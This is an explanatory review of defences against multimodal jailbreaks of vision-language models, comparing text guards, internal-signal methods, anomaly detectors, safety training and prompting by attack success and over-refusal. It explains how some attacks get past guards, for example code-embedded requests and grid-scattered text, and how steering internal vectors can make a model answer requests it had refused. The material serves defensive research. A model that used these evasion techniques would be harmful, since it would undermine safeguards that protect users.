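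These harmless pictures showed written requests chosen because they sound harmful, so the figures do not measure how often the guards would block a transcribed receipt or a description of a holiday photograph. That rate is probably much lower.

### Why did so many requests still get through?

Without a defence, at least one of the eleven attacks succeeded on 89% of requests to Qwen2.5-VL and 94% of requests to InternVL3. With transcription, restatement and the strongest guard, the figures were still 68% and 70%. The next table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL. Each cell shows the percentage of requests on which at least one attack succeeded, followed by the percentage of harmless requests the model refused. Without any guard, it refused 26% of harmless requests.

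| Guard | Guard alone | With transcription and restatement | With re-screening too |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77% / 48% | 68% / 62% | 43% / 83% |
| Qwen3Guard | 75% / 49% | 68% / 62% | 50% / 83% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 84% / 65% | 71% / 59% | 63% / 85% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% / 29% | 78% / 33% | 49% / 36% |
| ThinkGuard | 79% / 44% | 81% / 47% | 58% / 62% |

Two attacks account for most of the successes that remained after the first two steps. On 18% to 27% of requests, depending on the guard, only the code attack succeeded, and on another 6% to 13%, only the grid attack did.

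The code attack contains no picture, so transcription adds nothing, and restatement can make the attack harder to detect. Llama Guard 3 blocked 94% of these requests in their original form but only 21% after restatement. The restatement tended to describe the programming task and omit the harmful request hidden in its data. As a result, best-of-suite success against Llama Guard 3 rose from 66% to 78%.

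The guard misses the grid attack for a different reason. The transcript contains the scattered pieces, but a one- or two-sentence restatement often loses the connection between them. WildGuard blocked none of these requests on its own, 29% when it checked the restatement, and 84% when it checked the transcript as well.

Re-screening therefore undoes much of the harm caused by restatement. It lowered best-of-suite success for all five guards on both models, significantly so in eight of the ten combinations after correction for multiple tests. Transcription and restatement without re-screening produced no significant reduction in any combination.

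That second result depends almost entirely on the code attack. When Zhang and colleagues left it out, the first two steps produced a significant reduction in nine combinations, while re-screening did so in only two. When they counted only image attacks, the first two steps produced a significant reduction in eight. The figure of 68% to 70% is therefore fair for an attacker who can switch to text, but it understates how well transcription works against requests in pictures.

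ECSO did much worse on the same eleven attacks. Best-of-suite attack success was 86% for Qwen2.5-VL and 95% for InternVL3, about the same as with no defence, probably partly because the five text attacks give ECSO no picture to describe. Its descriptions were also long, so it took 3.3 times as long as a guard alone, compared with 1.9 times for transcription and restatement.

### Was any combination both safe and usable?

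Five guards, two models and three versions of the defence (guard alone, with two steps, and with all three) make 30 configurations. None of them brought best-of-suite success down to 40%, at any level of over-refusal. WildGuard with all three steps came closest, at 43%, but the system refused 83% of the harmless requests. On InternVL3, success with all three steps ranged from 49% to 69%, and over-refusal from 64% to 91%. That model refused about 60% of the harmless requests even without a guard, so no guard placed in front of it could have brought over-refusal much below that.

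Llama Guard 3 on Qwen2.5-VL offers the most usable compromise. With all three steps, over-refusal was only about 10 points higher than with no defence. But at least one attack still succeeded on 49% of requests, a rate few operators would consider safe.

Adjusting the guards' thresholds did not remove the problem. The team tried every threshold for each guard separately with Qwen2.5-VL. Even when over-refusal was allowed to reach 60%, the lowest best-of-suite success was 56%.

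Adding SemanticSmooth, a different kind of defence that varies a request and takes a majority vote, helped more. On its own, it cut the success rate of the code attack from 59% to 2% because its rewording destroyed the code, but it left the pictures unchanged. Combined with WildGuard and all three steps, it lowered best-of-suite success to 30%, but over-refusal was still 84%. Zhang and colleagues tested this combination on only one guard and one model, and treat it as a promising direction.

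The team presents the gap in their results as a pattern in the transcription defences they tried, and they do not rule out a better one. The two models and the guards are all small and open, and all the harmless requests come from one benchmark. With 100 harmful requests, each success rate has a margin of error of about 8 to 10 points, so the difference between 43% and 40% means little by itself. The pattern across guards is more reliable, because it held when the team repeated the 30 configurations on 100 new harmful requests without changing any settings.

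The results also depend on how the transcription and restatement prompts are worded. On nine of the attacks, one rewording lowered best-of-suite success from 45% to 28% but raised over-refusal from 64% to 79%. The new wording increased the guard's block rate more for harmless requests than for harmful ones.

The study leaves out attacks without readable text, such as pixel noise, because they give the model nothing to transcribe. It also tests only guards that screen the input, so it does not show how many of the remaining attacks would be caught by screening the output.

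### What does a transcript leave out?

A text guard can judge only what the transcript contains, which depends on the model that writes it. Zhang and colleagues checked how often the model's restatement still expressed the original request after an image attack. InternVL3 preserved the request in 83% of cases and Qwen2.5-VL in 61%. For the grid attack, the rates were 59% and 16%.

A transcript can miss symbols that contain no words. The transcription prompt in *Blind, Not Weak* calls for every word in the picture but allows only one sentence for everything else, which would have to cover a hate symbol on a flag, a badge in a corner and a threatening gesture. Even a longer description would contain only what the model had recognised. In earlier tests, vision-language models often reported a brand name for logos that had no writing, and they missed most hate symbols and most words formed by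 the objects in a scene. A guard that relies on their transcripts would inherit these errors.

Transcription could help with an inserted safety badge because the transcript might mention it in words that a person can inspect. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) gives this as a reason for converting memes entirely into text. But if the badge contains a claim such as "approved", the guard receives that claim along with the harmful request. None of the transcription studies tested whether this would change the guard's verdict.

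**Layout.** Position, size and arrows can determine what a picture means, but a plain transcript keeps only the words. For example, two labels may be harmless in a list but harmful when an arrow connects them. Gou and colleagues' elephant example shows the same loss with a harmless question. Including the user's question in the instruction helped there because it made clear which detail mattered, but this may not help if an attacker's question is deliberately vague.

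Extracted words are often a poor substitute for a whole meme. *I Came, I Saw, I Explained* (2026) tested eight models on figurative meaning in memes. Removing the picture hurt every model's performance more than removing the text did, for irony in one collection and sarcasm in another. Almost all the models also needed both picture and text to recognise metaphors. A description of the image may restore some of what the extracted words lack, which is why the hate-speech study calls it crucial. However, the person or model writing the description has to notice the relevant detail.

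Sometimes the harm comes from the state of the scene in an image, while the question about it sounds innocent. *Reading Scene States* (2026) tested such image-question pairs on Qwen3-VL. ShieldGemma 2, which received only the images, blocked 21.8% of them, and filters that received only the questions caught fewer. A transcription defence would at least give the same guard both the question and a description of the image. The study did not test one, so it does not show how much of the harm a description would capture.

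Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing this in *VLSBench*. They first showed that many older tests do not measure it at all. Let *J* be a safety judge, *T* the written question and *I* the picture. If a pair is unsafe and

*J*(*T*, *I*) = *J*(*T*),

the judge reaches the same verdict without the picture, because the question already reveals the harm. In four older test sets, this was true of nearly every pair that the judge considered unsafe. One of them was VLSafe, where the judge found 91.4% of the pairs unsafe, and for 91.1% the question alone was enough. ECSO's strong results on VLSafe therefore say little about whether its descriptions preserve harmful meaning. Its results on MM-SafetyBench are better evidence, because most of the harmful content there is in the pictures.

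Hu and colleagues then built a set of about 2,200 question-picture pairs in which the question sounds harmless and the danger comes from the picture. For 200 of these pairs, they replaced the picture with a caption and measured the share of responses that were refusals or included a safety warning.

| Model | Question with picture | Question only | Question with caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 16.0% | 29.5% | 22.5% |
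| InternVL2.5 (8B) | 17.0% | 12.5% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B, text only) | not applicable | 13.5% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B, text only) | not applicable | 20.5% | 33.5% |

Captions made Qwen2-VL safer and helped the two text-only models compared with the question alone, but they made InternVL2.5 less safe. The team's conclusion that captions make models safer overall therefore doesn't hold for every model. Qwen2-VL was safer still when it received no information about the picture. Even in the best case, two-thirds of the responses contained neither a refusal nor a warning. Some captions may have omitted the dangerous detail, and some models may have failed to connect it with the question. The experiment does not separate these causes, and a better transcript would fix only the first. The models tested were general ones answering the question, so a dedicated guard might do better with the same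 captions.

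## Do a model's internal signals or unusual image-text pairs reveal an attack?

The vectors inside a model may contain more information about a picture than the transcript the model writes. Some defences therefore read or change those vectors, which requires access to the model's internals. Another approach looks for unusual pairings of pictures and questions, and doesn't require that access. Whether the internal vectors can help depends on why a model answers a harmful request that comes with a picture.

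### Does the model miss the harm or fail to refuse it?

One explanation is that the picture stops the model from recognising the harm. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested this on two older open models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*. They paired requests with related pictures, then made a text-only version of each pair by replacing the picture with a caption. For each layer, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the layer's vectors to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

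The probes were about 90% accurate on the text versions but only about 65% accurate on the versions with pictures. Probes trained on text classified about 70% of the harmful requests with pictures as safe. Zou and colleagues concluded that a picture shifts the model's vectors towards those of safe requests. Attacks succeeded more often when this shift was larger.

Wei, Li and colleagues (March 2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, object that this evidence comes mainly from requests whose harmful words were moved from the text to the picture. For example, a question about hacking becomes a question about "this activity" next to a picture of hacking. The model may then fail because the wording is vaguer, or because a picture cannot easily express an abstract harm such as fraud. The team therefore studied requests that stayed openly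 harmful in writing and only gained a picture. Even a blank picture, which could not hide or change the request, raised the success rate of attacks on LLaVA-1.5 by 28% on one test set.

Their explanation is that the model recognises the harm but still does not refuse. They divided inputs into harmless requests, harmful requests the model refused, and harmful requests it answered. Probes on the middle and late layers separated the three groups almost perfectly. If the model had mistaken the answered harmful requests for harmless ones, those two groups should have overlapped. Many of the harmful answers also contained warnings, for example that the activity was illegal.

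This evidence is weaker than it looks because the harmless requests came from ordinary training data and the harmful ones from attack sets, so a probe could separate them by topic or style. The team also found the warnings by searching for keywords, including phrases such as "please note that" and "it is essential to", which are common in harmless instructions.

*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that a model can correctly identify a hazardous detail in a picture and still judge the picture safe. The researchers made 60 pairs of pictures that differ only in one small region, such as a traffic light that is red in only one of the two. They asked three open models whether each picture was safe in combination with a request such as "Can I cross now?", and separately asked about the visible detail, such as whether the light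 was red. The models judged an unsafe picture to be safe in 78 cases, but in 61 of these they answered the question about the detail correctly.

The team then traced where the model lost the information about the hazard. A model processes the picture before the text and bases its verdict mainly on the text's vectors. In 59 of the 61 cases, the model had judged both pictures of the pair safe. In these cases, the vectors of the changed region differed as much as in pairs that the model judged correctly, but the text's vectors moved only 9% to 20% as far towards "unsafe". When the team asked about the visible detail instead, the text's vectors moved 75% to 85% as far as in the correctly judged pairs.

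Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues then strengthened the text's attention to the picture tokens that pushed the answer most towards "unsafe". This corrected 32 of the 59 missed hazards, compared with at most 18 for simpler changes such as shifting the decision threshold. The experiment tested yes-or-no safety judgements about everyday hazards, so it does not show that the same change would stop a jailbreak.

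The two explanations probably apply to different requests. When the written request is openly harmful, the more plausible explanation is that the model recognises the harm but fails to refuse. When the harm is only in the picture, or in its combination with the text, the model may identify the relevant object without recognising the danger. Both explanations are compatible with the earlier finding from *MMAligner* that harmful requests with pictures often fall short of the refusal boundary.

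### Removing the shift that prevents refusal

Wei and colleagues turned their explanation into a defence called JRS-Rem. Let *h*(*x*) be the model's vector at one layer for an input *x*, taken at the last position before the answer begins, and let *h*(*x′*) be the vector for the same text without the picture. The picture's total effect is

Δ*h* = *h*(*x*) − *h*(*x′*).

Most of this difference is ordinary information about the picture. To isolate the part related to jailbreaks, the team averaged the vectors of 50 harmful requests that the model had answered (μ_jail) and 50 that it had refused (μ_ref). The direction from refusal to jailbreak is

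*d* = (μ_jail − μ_ref) / ‖μ_jail − μ_ref‖,

and the jailbreak-related shift is the distance that the picture moves the input along it:

*s*(*x*) = Δ*h* · *d*.

If this shift makes up more than a fifth of the length of Δ*h*, the defence subtracts it:

*ĥ*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) − *s*(*x*)*d*.

JRS-Rem makes this subtraction at every layer before the model produces the first word. At a given layer, the result is *ĥ*(*x*) · *d* = *h*(*x′*) · *d*. The input is then as close to refusal as it would have been without the picture, and the rest of the visual information is unchanged. If the model would have refused the text alone, it should now refuse the text with the picture too. Because JRS-Rem only removes the picture's effect on refusal, it offers no protection against jailbreaks that use only text.

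The table gives results for openly harmful requests paired with a picture that combines a generated scene and written keywords. RedTeam2K is a set of 2,000 harmful requests, and MM-Vet tests ordinary abilities such as recognition, reading and arithmetic.

| Model | Attack success, HADES | Attack success, MM-SafetyBench | Attack success, RedTeam2K | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 84.9% → 12.4% | 81.4% → 11.7% | 49.8% → 21.9% | 32.1 → 31.6 |
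| InternVL-Chat (19B) | 31.7% → 6.1% | 73.1% → 5.7% | 43.6% → 9.6% | 39.5 → 38.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 11.1% → 2.0% | 17.4% → 4.3% | 13.8% → 2.3% | 57.6 → 56.4 |
| Qwen3-VL (8B) | 2.4% → 0.9% | 6.0% → 2.9% | 7.0% → 3.1% | 54.5 → 54.1 |

The newest model refused nearly all of these requests without the defence, which left little to improve. The defence reduced the models' usefulness only slightly because harmless inputs rarely exceeded the threshold. On two other general tests, five of the six models kept the same scores, while Qwen3-VL lost 1.5 points on school science questions and less than 1% of its score on the other test. None of these tests uses harmless requests that sound harmful, so they do not measure how often JRS-Rem would cause needless refusals.

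The direction affects refusal. Subtracting a component of the same size along a random direction left LLaVA-1.5's attack success rate on HADES at 84.2%. Adding the shift to harmful requests that the model had refused made it answer 68% to 80% of them, compared with at most 1.6% for a random direction. In one test, an attacker who knew the defence raised the success rate only from 12% to 14%.

These experiments do not prove that the model had recognised the harm, because pushing a vector towards refusal could work even if it had not. A comparison with ShiftDC, which Zou and colleagues built on their own explanation, is more informative. This defence removes the part of the shift that makes a harmful request look harmless. In Wei and colleagues' tests, it lowered LLaVA-1.5's rate on HADES only to 72.9%, which suggests that misperceived harm was not the main problem there. ShiftDC worked much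 better on another model, ShareGPT4V, lowering the rate from 71.7% to 26.5%, but JRS-Rem lowered it to 2.1%.

JRS-Rem also reduced the success of attacks in which only the picture was harmful. On HADES, the attack success rate fell from 67.0% to 35.3% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 67.7% to 3.6% for InternVL-Chat. This is harder to explain, because the text alone is harmless and returning to the text-only position should not make the model refuse. Part of the drop may come from vaguer answers, since a response counts as a refusal unless at least two of three judges find it harmful.

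### How HiddenDetect reads a refusal signal

A defender can also use the vectors to detect attacks, without changing them. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is based on the observation that refusal words can become more prominent inside a model before it writes anything. Its detector needs no training and works in four steps.

1. Build a refusal direction. The team collected words that were common in the model's refusals, then added related words that ranked high in its internal layers. The final list has 20 entries, including "sorry", "illegal" and "warning". The refusal vector *r* has one number for every entry in the model's vocabulary, with 1 for the listed words and 0 for all others.
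2. Measure the signal at each layer. A model's output layer converts its last internal vector into a score for every word. HiddenDetect applies the same conversion to the vector at each layer *l*, which gives *h*_l, and computes *F*_l = cos(*h*_l, *r*).
3. Find the layers that separate safe from unsafe inputs. For six harmful and six harmless examples, the team subtracted the average *F*_l of the harmless ones from that of the harmful ones. They kept the range from the first to the last layer at which this difference was larger than at the final layer. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6, these were layers 16 to 29.
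4. Score a new input. The score is the area under the curve of *F*_l over the selected layers. If it exceeds a threshold, the system flags the input.

Detection depends heavily on which layers are used. On FigStep's rendered text, the selected layers gave an AUROC of 0.830, all layers together gave 0.640, and the layers left after removing the selected ones gave 0.502, which is about chance. Jiang and colleagues also found that the refusal signal peaked later when an indirect harmful request came with a generated picture, and that attacks with later peaks succeeded more often. This fits the idea that the model's internal response to the harm is too weak or too late to produce a refusal.

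In its developers' main test on LLaVA-1.6, with harmless inputs from MM-Vet, HiddenDetect reached an AUROC of 0.997 on MM-SafetyBench and 0.846 on FigStep. *SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, 2026) later tested it on a LLaVA-1.6 model of the same size, also with harmless inputs from MM-Vet, but reported only 0.827 on MM-SafetyBench and 0.577 on FigStep. The gap probably reflects differences in samples or setup, and it is large enough that neither set of figures reliably predicts how HiddenDetect would perform elsewhere.

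The method may also work poorly on some models. When Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied it to Qwen2.5-VL in *Counterfactual Neighborhood Risk Fields*, the selection rule kept only one layer. At the threshold set with the 12 examples, HiddenDetect flagged 40% of attacks on that model.

### Training a detector on harmless pairs

SelfGuard, the detector that Jing and colleagues introduced in November 2026, examines the image and text without using the protected model's internals. CLIP converts both into vectors, and a few small networks score how far the pair departs from ordinary pairs. The team trained these networks on 239 harmless pairs from a newer version of MM-Vet and on artificial deviations made from them. The detector therefore doesn't need training examples of real attacks, which soon go out of date.

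The mismatch score measures whether the picture and the text belong together. To create deviations, the team gave pictures the wrong questions, replaced key terms in the text, or blacked out half of the picture. A classifier *C* learned to tell these from genuine pairs, and its estimated probability of a mismatch is the score:

*S*_mismatch = *C*(*f*_i, *f*_q).

The harmful-concept score compares the picture and the text with stored descriptions of 13 harmful categories. This produces two lists of weights, *z*_i and *z*_q, showing which descriptions each one resembles most. For training, the team added short harmful phrases to harmless texts and pictures. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, produces the copies *ẑ*_i and *ẑ*_q. The training pushes the copies for harmless pairs towards evenly spread weights, so a pair that strongly resembles a few harmful concepts should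 produce a larger error:

*S*_concept = ‖*ẑ*_i − *z*_i‖² + ‖*ẑ*_q − *z*_q‖².

The format score is meant to catch requests in disguise. The team made harmless variants by paraphrasing the text or cropping the picture, and manipulated variants by adding role-play instructions and distracting phrases. If *s*⁺ is the input's similarity to harmless variants and *s*⁻ its similarity to manipulated ones, then

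*S*_format = −log[e^(*s*⁺) / (e^(*s*⁺) + e^(*s*⁻))].

SelfGuard takes a weighted sum of the three scores, with weights learned during training. The next table compares the full system's AUROC with that of each score alone and of other detectors. JailBreakV-28K is another collection of multimodal attacks.

| Detector | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | JailBreakV-28K |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfGuard, all three scores | 0.977 | 0.982 | 0.977 |
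| Mismatch score only | 0.875 | 0.905 | 0.916 |
| Harmful-concept score only | 0.914 | 0.846 | 0.782 |
| Format score only | 0.854 | 0.791 | 0.825 |
| JailDAM | 0.947 | 0.961 | 0.947 |
| GradSafe (7B) | 0.851 | 0.680 | 0.908 |
| HiddenDetect (13B) | 0.830 | 0.862 | 0.863 |
| LlavaGuard (7B) | 0.743 | 0.836 | 0.843 |

JailDAM, the closest competitor, also trains on harmless data and compares inputs with stored unsafe concepts. SelfGuard beats it by only two to three points. The mismatch score does fairly well on its own, so unusual image-text pairs can help reveal attacks, at least in these test sets.

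SelfGuard uses some harmful data. Its stored concepts describe harmful content, and the team chose its decision thresholds using 60 harmful examples from MM-SafetyBench. These thresholds affect the false-alarm rates but not the AUROC figures.

### Does SelfGuard detect harm or just text?

These AUROC figures come from comparing attack sets with MM-Vet. FigStep images consist of text, while MM-Vet contains many ordinary pictures, so a detector that flagged every text-heavy image could score well without recognising any harm.

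Jing and colleagues took harmful requests from FigStep, varied the font, size and colour, and covered part of the text. They ran two controls, comparing these pictures first with ordinary photographs and questions from MM-Vet, and then with harmless questions from XSTest, a set designed to reveal exaggerated caution. They had turned the XSTest questions into pictures with the same style and distortions.

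| AUROC on harmful rendered text | Compared with ordinary photographs | Compared with harmless rendered text |
|---|---|---|
| SelfGuard | 0.9987 | 0.9980 |
| HiddenDetect (13B) | 0.9669 | 0.5920 |
| JailDAM | 0.8262 | 0.5446 |
| HiddenDetect (7B) | 0.8101 | 0.1698 |

In the comparison with photographs, only the harmful pictures contain rendered requests, so the results cannot show whether a detector responds to harm or just to the presence of text. When the harmless pictures also contained rendered text, JailDAM and the larger HiddenDetect did little better than chance, so their good results against photographs probably depended on the presence or look of the writing. The smaller HiddenDetect did far worse than chance, usually giving harmless questions a higher score than harmful ones. Its refusal vector includes words such as "dangerous" and "illegal", so it may have responded to alarming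 language in harmless questions.

SelfGuard's result hardly changed, so the presence of text cannot explain it. However, the two groups may still have differed in their written instructions. Each harmless picture came with the same instruction, to answer the question in the image, but the paper does not report whether the harmful pictures did too. If the harmful pictures kept the wording that usually accompanies FigStep pictures, SelfGuard could have separated the groups by the instruction alone.

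SelfGuard's AUROC on FigStep also rose from 0.982 to 0.9987 when the team varied and partly covered the writing. A detector that relied on reading the request should have performed worse. The samples were not identical, so the increase is only weak evidence that SelfGuard relies on something else, but it is a reason to repeat the control with the same instruction for both groups.

SelfGuard did less well on other tests. On SIUO, a set of image-text pairs whose parts are harmless alone but unsafe together, its AUROC was 0.854, well above JailDAM's 0.585 but below SelfGuard's results on the three attack sets. At the team's chosen thresholds, it wrongly flagged 4% of harmless pairs whose picture and text matched loosely, 7% of harmless role-play requests, and 18% of harmless questions containing safety-related words. In another test, it caught 99% of the attacks but wrongly flagged 20% of the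 harmless prompts, which were long, complex or template-like.

SelfGuard might also react to an inserted badge. Some of the artificial deviations used to train it contain a harmless phrase placed at random on the picture, so it could learn to treat added words as suspicious. SelfGuard was not tested on safety symbols, and ordinary captions or watermarks might also raise the score.

### Comparing a request with similar known pairs

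Unfamiliar inputs are not necessarily harmful, and Wang and colleagues tried to measure unfamiliarity and harmfulness separately. Their October 2026 method, Counterfactual Neighborhood Risk Fields (CNRF), prepares altered versions of requests in advance rather than altering the incoming request. Each stored pair contains a harmful request and a harmless one that keeps the topic, names and use of the picture as similar as possible. For example, a request to carry out a harmful act might become a request to prevent it.

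The protected model processes both versions, and the system reduces its internal vectors to a few dimensions. Let *b*_i and *q*_i be the resulting vectors for the harmless and harmful members of pair *i*. Their midpoint is *m*_i, and the direction from harmless to harmful is *a*_i = *q*_i − *b*_i. A new request with vector *z* receives the coordinate

*c*_i(*z*) = 2(*z* − *m*_i) · *a*_i / ‖*a*_i‖².

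This value is −1 at the harmless member, 0 halfway and +1 at the harmful member. The system combines the directions of the nearest pairs into a risk score, using 16 pairs for Qwen2.5-VL and 4 for InternVL3. It also measures the distance to nearby harmless references to check whether the stored examples are relevant to the request.

If the resulting score exceeds a threshold, the model drafts an answer without sending it. The system sends the draft if it passes a check. Otherwise, the model writes a safer answer. A false alarm at the first stage therefore does not necessarily lead to a refusal.

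In practice, the method does not fully separate risk from unfamiliarity. For Qwen2.5-VL, only the risk score decides which requests go to review, but for InternVL3, unfamiliarity can raise a request's priority by a limited amount. For Gemma 3, the first stage compares the scores that the model gives to words for "harmful" and "safe" in eight of its layers, rather than using the stored pairs. This approach is closer to HiddenDetect.

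The table shows average attack success across five types of attack and the share of MOSSBench requests answered. MOSSBench is a set of harmless image-question pairs that models tend to refuse.

| Model | Attack success | Harmless MOSSBench requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 44.4% → 11.4% | 72.0% → 58.7% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 35.9% → 13.9% | 80.3% → 77.0% |
| InternVL3 (8B) | 29.9% → 10.7% | 76.7% → 70.3% |

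Scores on MM-Vet fell by up to 4.9 points, and responses to its questions took an average of 0.3 to 0.6 seconds longer. The first stage had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.95. It caught between 61% and 81% of attacks at a threshold that wrongly sent 5% of harmless requests to review.

Wang and colleagues tested on Qwen2.5-VL whether the choice of stored pairs matters. They measured AUROC only at false-alarm rates of 10% or less, with a maximum score of 100. The nearest pairs scored 89.2, compared with 75.2 for randomly chosen pairs. Keeping the nearest pairs but giving them directions from other pairs also lowered the score, to 75.3. Using every stored pair scored 85.9, so most of the benefit came from having matched pairs, and selecting the nearest ones added only about three points.

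The team used results on these same benchmarks to decide how many requests to send to review, so the figures may be somewhat better than an operator would get on new attacks.

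## How much do safety training, prompting and output screening stop?

A developer can train a vision-language model to refuse harmful requests that include images, or add a warning to its prompt. A separate check on the model's answers can catch some of the harmful ones that these defences miss.

### Training on pictures as well as text

Safety fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of how it should respond. VLGuard, a dataset that Zong and colleagues published in 2024, does this for vision-language models with harmful and harmless instructions about pictures. For a picture *v*, an instruction *x* and a desired answer *y*, this kind of training adjusts the model's weights to minimise

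*L* = −Σ_t log *p*(*y*_t | *v*, *x*, *y*_<t),

where *y*_t is one token of the answer and *y*_<t is everything before it. The desired answer to a harmful instruction is a refusal, and the desired answer to a harmless one is ordinary help. A model trained only on refusals could minimise *L* by refusing everything. Some later datasets, such as SPA-VL, contain preferences between answers instead of one correct answer for each request.

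It is hard to tell how much images add to safety training. Earlier studies found that training a model on text alone to unlearn harmful answers made it about as safe as training it on image-text pairs. The conference version of *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the tests, whose written questions usually reveal the harm. Equal scores on such tests do not show that text-only training is enough when the harm appears only in the image.

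Comparing an older model with a newer one gives a rough idea of what developers' own safety training achieves. *SafetyReminder* (Tang, Xin and colleagues, 2026) measured attack success on two open models before adding any defence. FigStep, which writes the request in the picture, succeeded 74.9% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 and 26.6% on the newer Qwen2-VL. Harmful requests from SPA-VL succeeded 45.6% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 and 1.5% on Qwen2-VL. But pixel noise succeeded 86.6% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 and 97.4% on Qwen2-VL. The two models differ in much besides safety training, so these gaps do not measure its effect, but they do show that a model can refuse almost all the harmful requests in one test set and still have almost no resistance to noise.

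### Adding a warning to the prompt

AdaShield adds a written warning to the user's request without changing the model's weights. It keeps a pool of warnings and picks the one that best fits each request. *The Safety Reminder* (Tang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the SafetyReminder study, compares AdaShield with two methods that use learned prompts. A learned prompt is a short series of vectors that training adjusts directly, so it need not correspond to any words. Prompt tuning puts these vectors before the request, while SafetyReminder inserts them into the answer as the model writes it.

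The next table shows average attack success for three sets of harmful requests (FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and VLSafe) and for three strengths of pixel noise. The last column shows how often the model refused harmless questions from MM-Vet.

| Model and defence | Harmful requests | Pixel noise | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, no defence | 76.1% | 94.2% | 0.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, AdaShield | 50.6% | 91.9% | 29.4% |
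| LLaVA-1.5, prompt tuning | 3.9% | 61.8% | 3.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5, SafetyReminder | 3.2% | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| Qwen2-VL, no defence | 19.9% | 95.4% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2-VL, AdaShield | 5.6% | 19.7% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2-VL, prompt tuning | 0.2% | 53.0% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2-VL, SafetyReminder | 0.7% | 7.9% | 4.6% |

On LLaVA-1.5, AdaShield lowered attack success from 76% to 32% on VLSafe, where the written question is openly harmful, but only from 79.7% to 78.9% on FigStep, where the harmful request is in the image. On Qwen2-VL, it lowered the FigStep rate from 34.0% to 9.7%. Tang and colleagues conclude that AdaShield works best on models with stronger safety training. That makes sense, because a warning like AdaShield's can only prompt a model to use what it has already learned about refusing.

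Attack success alone can mislead. On a third model, MiniGPT-v2, AdaShield reduced attack success to zero on all three sets of harmful requests, but the model also refused 75.9% of the harmless questions, compared with 11.9% without the defence. All these figures for AdaShield come from a team with a competing method, and AdaShield's developers might have chosen better settings.

Prompt tuning stopped nearly all the harmful requests but far fewer of the noise attacks. Tang and colleagues trained it on the same data as SafetyReminder, so the data cannot explain why SafetyReminder did better. SafetyReminder inserts the prompt later, uses a detector to decide when to insert it, and has an extra training objective, and any of these could account for the better results.

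### Interrupting an answer that has already started

SafetyReminder is based on a pattern that Tang and colleagues call delayed safety awareness. A jailbroken model may give harmful instructions and then end with a warning that the activity is illegal. In LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, words associated with safety appeared mainly at the beginning and end of answers. When the team began the model's answer with a few harmful words, the safety words shifted further towards the end.

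A warning at the end of an answer is weak evidence that the model has only just recognised the harm, because it may have learned to end answers that way. The team found better evidence in the model's internal vectors for 600 paired prompts, which had similar text but different pictures, one harmful and one harmless. The vectors for the two groups were easy to separate when the model began its answer and harder to separate midway through.

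The final version of SafetyReminder uses this in three steps:

1. **Train a safety classifier.** The team ran 256 harmful and 256 harmless written prompts through the model and recorded the last layer's vector, *h*, for each. They kept the few directions along which these vectors varied most, *V*, and trained a classifier to return the probability of harm, *f*(*h*) = σ(*w* · *V*ᵀ(*h* − μ) + *b*). Here μ is the average vector, *w* and *b* are learned, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.
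2. **Learn the reminder.** The reminder is four vectors long. During training, it follows an unfinished answer. If that answer is harmful, the model should now refuse, and if it is harmless, the model should carry on as if nothing had been inserted. The training loss is *L* = *L*_gen + 0.05 · *L*_cls, where *L*_gen measures how far the model's continuation is from the desired one and *L*_cls measures the classifier's error.
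3. **Insert it when needed.** After every 16 tokens of an answer, the system temporarily adds the reminder and runs the classifier. If the probability of harm exceeds 0.8, the reminder stays and steers the model towards a refusal. Otherwise, the system removes it and the answer continues.

The model's weights do not change. Attack success fell sharply for every type of attack the team tried:

| Attack | LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | Qwen2-VL (7B) |
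|---|---|---|
| Request written in the picture (FigStep) | 74.9% → 2.6% | 26.6% → 0.3% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 58.2% → 12.7% | 13.2% → 1.3% |
| Pixel noise | 86.6% → 4.4% | 97.4% → 8.0% |
| Meaningless characters added to the text | 94.0% → 5.0% | 79.0% → 9.0% |
| Pixel noise with a reworded request | 97.0% → 4.0% | 82.0% → 9.0% |

Tang and colleagues suggest that harm is easier to detect once it starts to appear in the answer, which would explain why one defence works against such different attacks. BlueSuffix, which cleans the image and rewrites the prompt, lowered the noise attack's success rate on LLaVA-1.5 to 38.4%, but FigStep still succeeded 72.3% of the time. This supports the expectation that purification does little against a request written in the picture. ASTRA, which steers the model's internal vectors away from directions associated with attacks, did better than SafetyReminder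 against pixel noise on both models.

The team also removed each part of the training loss in turn. On LLaVA-1.5, four attacks succeeded 78.4% of the time on average without a defence and 6.2% with the full method. When the team trained the reminder only to make the classifier recognise harm, and not to make the model refuse, the attacks still succeeded 74.7% of the time. This fits the view that models can recognise harm and still answer. But the reminder may also have learned to produce vectors that satisfy the classifier without making the model any better at recognising harm, which is the explanation Tang and colleagues favour. The reminder also made harmful and harmless inputs easy to separate again, but this proves little because the team had trained it to do so.

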